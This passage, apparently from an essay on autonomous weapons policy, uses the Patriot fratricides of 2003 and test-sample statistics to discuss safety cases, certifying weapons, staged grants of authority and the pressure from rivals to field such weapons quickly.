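Better figures exist for the Patriot, an American air defence system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was tracking the plane and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

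The first victims were the two crew members of a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad and did not reflect the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet.

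On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the battery fired because officers had ordered the launchers to be made ready while the system was still set to fire automatically.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed eight, and probably the ninth. The board criticised the reliance on automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where there were only a few missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The electronic identification system had also performed badly in earlier exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The board wanted operators to have more control.

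The Patriot's error rate depends on whether we divide by engagements or by friendly flights. Two of its 11 engagements were wrongful, or 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 52%. The rate per friendly flight is two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000, with an interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Not every flight passed near a Patriot, so the true rate per encounter was probably higher. Defenders and critics of the weapon could each quote an accurate rate that favors their case.

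Even the nine successes are a small sample. If all nine count, we can be 95% confident only that the Patriot would have stopped at least 72% of such missiles.

The fratricides also illustrate how rare errors become likely over many flights. If the Patriot were to misclassify a friendly aircraft on one flight in 100, and electronic identification were to fail independently on one in 100, both safeguards would fail together on one flight in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights, that would happen about four times.

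In the Tornado case, a human crew was the last safeguard, and it failed too. People who want a human to approve every attack therefore cannot assume that this approval will prevent mistakes. But the crew's failure does not show that a machine would do better alone, since the crew was relying on a machine that was wrong.

### A safety case for a weapon

With samples this small, the argument for a weapon needs more than a count of failures. A safety case combines the count with evidence about how the weapon's parts work and how they can fail. It starts with a claim about a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

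Suppose an army wants to claim that a laser guarding a base would fire at no more than one in a million crewed aircraft that pass. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take three million passes without an error. But the laser might have two safeguards, an image classifier that distinguishes aircraft from drones and a cut-off switch that blocks the beam whenever air traffic data show an aircraft nearby. If each fails on at most one pass in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on at most one pass in a million. Testers could support each of the two lower-level claims with 3,000 passes without an error, or 6,000 in all.

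The result now depends almost entirely on whether the two safeguards are independent. If one pass in 10,000 involves something that defeats both, the laser will fire at about one aircraft in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. For example, a damaged aircraft might fly strangely enough to be misclassified and also have a dead transponder, so that it is missing from the air traffic data. No number of passes by healthy aircraft would reveal this problem, so testers would have to think of it and then stage it with the beam off.

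A good safety case for a weapon includes the work of people whose job is to make it fail. They should be independent of the developer and able to study the weapon, just as the researchers who beat KataGo could practise against it. The army should record how long they tried and what they found. Finding nothing after a year with a large budget is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon, though an enemy may still find a weakness they missed.

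A safety case also has to cover the operators, the communications and the rules for switching the weapon on. The Patriot's missiles did what the system directed, and the errors came from a combination of software, training and missing information.

### Certifying the weapon instead of approving each attack

Many critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, has proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. Under her proposal, people would decide whether a weapon is fit for a certain kind of use before the army fields it, and the weapon would have to do better than people in rigorous, objective tests.

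Regulators treat aircraft similarly. They approve an autopilot for certain conditions, after the manufacturer has produced the required evidence, rather than approving each landing. Directive 3000.09 already partly follows this approach, since it requires reviews before use and does not require a person to approve every attack. Unlike Cummings's proposal, it does not explicitly require better-than-human performance.

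Her proposal would be difficult for today's weapons to satisfy, which is part of its appeal. She has warned for years that neural networks can fail badly on images that differ slightly from their training data. A strict certifier would therefore reject many weapons whose targets a tired officer might approve one by one.

The value of certification depends on who does it, though. Airline passengers are protected by a regulator that answers to the public and can ground a plane, whereas an army that certifies its own weapon has an interest in using it, and foreign civilians have no say. Certification would also have to lapse when the software, the surroundings or the enemy's tactics changed substantially, as the senior approvals do now. It still would not satisfy anyone who believes that a human must decide before each killing, however well the weapon performs.

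### Extending authority in stages

Certification can be granted in stages. Suppose a health service wants to let an AI prescribe acne cream. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, the physician reviews only a sample.

If the AI made no errors with the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put its error rate at no more than about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. An AI with a true error rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of making no errors with the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of making none with all 500. Those limits may be good enough for acne cream, but they would be a poor basis for letting a weapon choose whom to kill.

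An army could follow the same pattern. The weapon might first only record what it would have attacked, then propose targets for a person to approve, and then attack on its own in a narrow class of cases. After a wrongful attack or a serious near miss, the army would move it back a stage. The army should write down these rules beforehand, because officers who have come to depend on a weapon will be tempted to excuse its failures.

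The approval stage can easily produce misleading evidence. If a person sees the machine's recommendation and has 45 seconds to approve it, 100 approvals mostly show that the person trusted the machine. The army would learn more if people chose targets first, without seeing the recommendation, and somebody later investigated the cases where their choices differed from the machine's.

Reviewing decisions afterwards also prevents less harm when the decisions are attacks. A physician who finds a bad prescription can usually stop the treatment before it does much harm, but an officer who finds a wrongful attack can only prevent the next one. Limiting the weapon to ten attacks before each review would at least stop a single flaw from causing hundreds of deaths.

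### Two weapons compared

The evidence an army could realistically gather depends on the weapon. Emil Michael's example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. At the other extreme is a weapon that picks out armed people in a city and attacks them without human approval. The figures in the claims below are illustrative.

| | Laser over a base | Weapon that selects people in a city |
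|---|---|---|
| Claim | At this base, it stops more drones than human gunners do and fires at no more than one in a million passing crewed aircraft | In this district, for the next six hours, no more than one in 1,000 of its attacks is wrongful, and soldiers would do worse |
| Trials needed | Thousands of shots at drones, and thousands of aircraft passes with the beam off | About 3,000 independent engagements without a wrongful one, and a comparison with soldiers |
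| What a test range can reproduce | Drones, swarms, darkness, dust, and friendly aircraft without working transponders | Streets, rubble, jamming, and actors carrying rifles or tools |
| What it cannot reproduce | Drones and tricks that the enemy has not yet invented, and very rare air traffic | Fear, real hostility, fighters hiding among neighbours, and the enemy's next disguise |
| What remains a decision of value | How much danger to aircrews and people below is acceptable to protect the base | Who counts as taking part in the fighting, how much doubt is too much, and how many civilian deaths are excessive |

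Much of the evidence for the laser is practical to collect. Each shot uses electricity instead of an expensive missile, so testers can fire many. They can also run the system at a real base with the beam disabled. If 50 aircraft pass each day, the system can be tested on 3,000 passes in 60 days, and air traffic controllers can usually confirm what each aircraft was. Mistakes about drones matter less, because shooting down a friendly one destroys equipment but harms nobody unless the wreckage hits someone.

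The enemy will adapt, so the army would have to keep testing. If an opponent finds a drone that the laser cannot recognise, the drone will usually get through, and the army will notice. It is more worrying if an opponent gets the laser to fire at a friendly aircraft. The cut-off switch guards against this if it is independent of the classifier.

Laws and treaties aside, trials for the weapon in the city run into a problem straight away, because nobody can let it fire at volunteers. Testers could instead build a mock town, fit the weapon with a harmless light beam and record whom it hits. Suppose that 50 actors each meet the weapon 60 times, for 3,000 encounters in all. These are not 3,000 independent trials, because a weapon that mistakes one actor's way of walking for a fighter's may do so every time. If n encounters are spread over actors who each take part m times, and two encounters with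 the same actor have a correlation of r, the number of independent trials they are worth is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r at 0.2, this is 3,000 / 12.8, or about 234. A perfect result would then support an upper limit of about 1.3% on the rate of wrongful attacks, 13 times the rate in the claim. The army could recruit more actors, but actors know that nobody will shoot them, so they do not freeze, run for their children or pick up a rifle to guard a shop.

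The weapon could also flag targets in a real city without firing. This test would provide the best available evidence about ordinary civilians without killing anyone. But someone would have to find out who the flagged people were, often without being able to ask them. People would also behave differently once the weapon began to fire, since both civilians and fighters run from gunfire.

Comparing the weapon with soldiers requires further trials. If soldiers wrongly shot somebody in 2% of encounters in the mock town and the weapon did so in 1%, testers would need about 2,300 independent encounters with soldiers and another 2,300 with the weapon to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fair comparison, the soldiers should have time to learn the weapon's job, and the weapon should face the same tricks as the soldiers, plus tricks meant for machines.

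Somebody has to answer the questions in the last row of the table before testers can score the weapon, so even flawless trials would not settle them.

The army could narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. It might let the weapon attack only people firing at troops at that moment, in a district that civilians have left. That removes many of the hard cases, though not that of the shopkeeper who stayed to defend the shop. Each restriction also reduces the weapon's military value, and at some point the army might prefer to send a drone with a human operator.

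### Rivals who will not wait

Governments that gather this evidence carefully may face others that do not. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. If American forces wait for certainty, they may lose soldiers whom a good weapon could have saved, or lose a war.

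International rules are unlikely to remove this pressure soon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Countries did not commit to binding rules, and any one of them can block a decision in that forum.

The objection is right that delay can cause harm. In November Hegseth ordered officials to log any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Recording that harm is reasonable, but a commander who sees only the harm from waiting will nearly always choose to go ahead. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would add evidence of the harm that going ahead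 can cause.

A rival's decision to use a weapon also doesn't show that the weapon works. CSIS itself says that a Russian drone has come closest to full onboard autonomy but that nobody has really achieved it, though it later refers to "fully autonomous systems". Russia may learn quickly by testing such drones in combat, but the tests harm civilians. And fielding an American weapon first would be no advantage if an opponent fooled it into attacking its own side.

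The need for speed also varies between weapons. A base under attack by drones needs a defence now, and the exemption for such defences already lets the military skip the senior review. Testers can gather good evidence about the laser within months, so waiting for that evidence does fairly little harm. An army has less reason to hurry a weapon that hunts people in a city, because it can often use human-operated drones there instead.

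CSIS wants the military to gather evidence by experimenting with autonomy in its own training and exercises, and by studying where systems fail as it expands their authority. The Pentagon could do much of this while it builds its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants working in an initial form by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

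More testers and test ranges would also shorten the wait. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to CSIS. The same request would cut the budget of the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.
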